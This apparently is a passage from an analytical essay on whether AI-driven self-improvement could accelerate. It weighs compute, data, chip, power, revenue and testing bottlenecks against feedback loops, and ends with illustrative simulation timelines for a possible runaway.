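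Tadepalli applies similar reasoning to METR's estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI made researchers much more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for that extra computing power brings AI's share below half. This doesn't contradict METR's finding that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, because experiments and training are separate uses of chips. If Tadepalli is right, AI alone would have produced a much smaller speedup, and the loop depends more on new chips than it would if AI's share were 80 per cent.

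Laboratories can also get more out of the chips they have. Cunningham and colleagues model a second feedback loop, in which more efficient inference lets the same chips run more agents, which then find further efficiencies. This loop could take a laboratory past the threshold even if the main loop alone did not. It is probably weak at present, because METR's agents gained little from extra spending on NanoGPT.

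### Training compute and data

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they help. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability is algorithm quality multiplied by training compute, but compute also limits how much better algorithms can help. If compute is 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory has more compute. The real limit is less strict, but Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones.

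However, laboratories may have found methods that suit large runs simply because they expected their runs to keep growing. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well with a fixed amount, as university researchers already do. Rapid self-improvement might still be possible, but researchers would have to aim for it.

Experts also disagree about the role of data. Millidge (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress has been progress in data. Some of that progress can't continue for long. For instance, a laboratory can gain only once from removing the bad text in its training data. Ho and colleagues (2024) argue instead that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data, so a shortage of data would matter less.

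AI can also help make new data, especially training environments. OpenAI's agents still need help with most of this work, but that may change. Data that takes years to appear is a harder limit. As Anthropic notes, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Such delays hold back medicine much more than the optimisation of training code, so they mainly limit broad capabilities.

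### Chips and power

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, dismisses the idea of an AI that builds ever better AIs by itself. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), he argues that a system would also have to improve its training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Some self-improvement is possible without meeting all these requirements, because better algorithms can get more out of existing chips. The requirements are much more plausible for improvement without limit, since a fixed set of chips can do only so much computation, however good the algorithms are.

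New chips require factories, and data centres require electricity and permission to build. Anthropic lists chip fabrication, power grid expansion and the bandwidth between chips as possible constraints. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Even so, they cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

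Burtsev's simulations show how a shortage of computing capacity might slow improvement. He assumes that the higher of his two capability levels needs 100 times as much capacity as the lower one, and that capacity grows by about 28 per cent a year. In his weakly amplifying scenario, software alone would take just under 12 years to get from the lower level to the higher. Hardware causes no delay if the world has eight times the capacity needed for the lower level when software reaches it. If the world has only twice the capacity needed, getting to the higher level takes nearly 16 years. If it has only three quarters of the capacity needed, the lower level also arrives more than a year late.

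These figures depend heavily on the slow growth that Burtsev assumes. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, it would increase 100-fold in under four years. Hardware would then delay only a very rapid transition, unless that growth slowed.

### Revenue buys more inputs

Scarce inputs become less scarce if revenue from better models can buy more of them. Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026). So far in 2026, it has grown at an annual rate of 8-fold.

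The rising growth rate could come from Anthropic's growing share of total revenue rather than from either company speeding up. OpenAI's revenue has grown 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. If one company earns nine times as much as another, and they grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year respectively, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Todd considers it crucial whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it earns most of the revenue.

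Growth at these rates also can't last long unless the whole economy grows much faster. If the companies together earned $150 billion a year and that amount grew 8-fold each year, it would exceed the output of the entire world economy, a little over $100 trillion, in the fourth year. Cunningham and colleagues, who write that we may "run out of GDP", list this among their best evidence against acceleration.

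AI could make the economy grow faster, but that depends on broad capabilities. If progress stays narrow, revenue may stop paying for enough chips and power to relieve shortages, so the economic loop depends partly on the technical one. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

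### Recognising improvements

Testing can limit improvement in two ways. AI can't speed up a trial that has to run for weeks, so by Amdahl's law the trial takes up a growing share of each cycle as everything else gets faster. Faulty tests also let useless or harmful changes through, which reduces the share of each gain that reaches the successor.

Live Science reports a similar point from researchers in China who propose a five-level scale for self-improving systems. They note that self-improvement is not worth doing if developing and testing the next model takes more resources than the model's benefits justify. AI can reduce the resources needed by running trials and checking evaluators, so testing seems more likely to slow progress than to end it. Progress could still end in abilities that nobody knows how to score.

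### A ceiling, a slowdown and a runaway

Sceptics of unlimited improvement often treat three claims as one: that improvement has a limit, that it will slow soon, and that it can't accelerate out of control before it slows. Any of these can be true without the others.

In Jones's equation with a constant research staff, the growth rate of efficiency falls, but efficiency itself has no ceiling. If β is 0.5 and efficiency starts out growing at 100 per cent a year, the rate falls to 17 per cent after ten years, when efficiency has risen 36-fold, and to 2 per cent after a hundred years, when it has risen 2,600-fold.

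Improvement almost certainly can't continue without limit, because it needs chips, energy and time, which are finite. But we can't infer from this how high the limit is. Suppose algorithms can improve only by another factor of 700, as much as they did between 2019 and 2026. With the elasticity of 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use, that would still add about 43 index points without any more computing power. This is nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

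Evidence about bottlenecks is mainly relevant to whether progress will slow soon. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power. A laboratory that uses 1 per cent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold without buying more chips, but one that already uses 50 per cent can only double it.

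Progress at Anthropic has since sped up on a different measure, and METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck within the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because none of the capabilities it can measure has levelled off. That is weak evidence against a stall, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks much like exponential growth. A slowdown within a year or two is possible, but current evidence doesn't point to one.

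Whether improvement could run away before limits take hold depends on how far the reproduction number rises above 1, and for how long. The rough estimate of 0.6 suggests that no runaway had begun by mid-2026, but it can't rule out a later one. Burtsev's main scenarios all have the same frontier and differ only in the strength of the feedback, so a ceiling does little to answer this question.

| Gain | Years to the lower level | Years to the higher level | Years between | When the reproduction number exceeds 1 |
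|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 | Never |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 | Never |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 | Briefly, before the lower level |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 | From the start until between the two levels |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | From the start until after the higher level |

The years are again only illustrative. With the strongest feedback, the system gets from the lower level to the higher in about five months instead of 72 years, and the reproduction number falls below 1 only afterwards. With a gain of 0.5, the reproduction number never exceeds 1, but the system still reaches the higher level 22 years sooner than without feedback.
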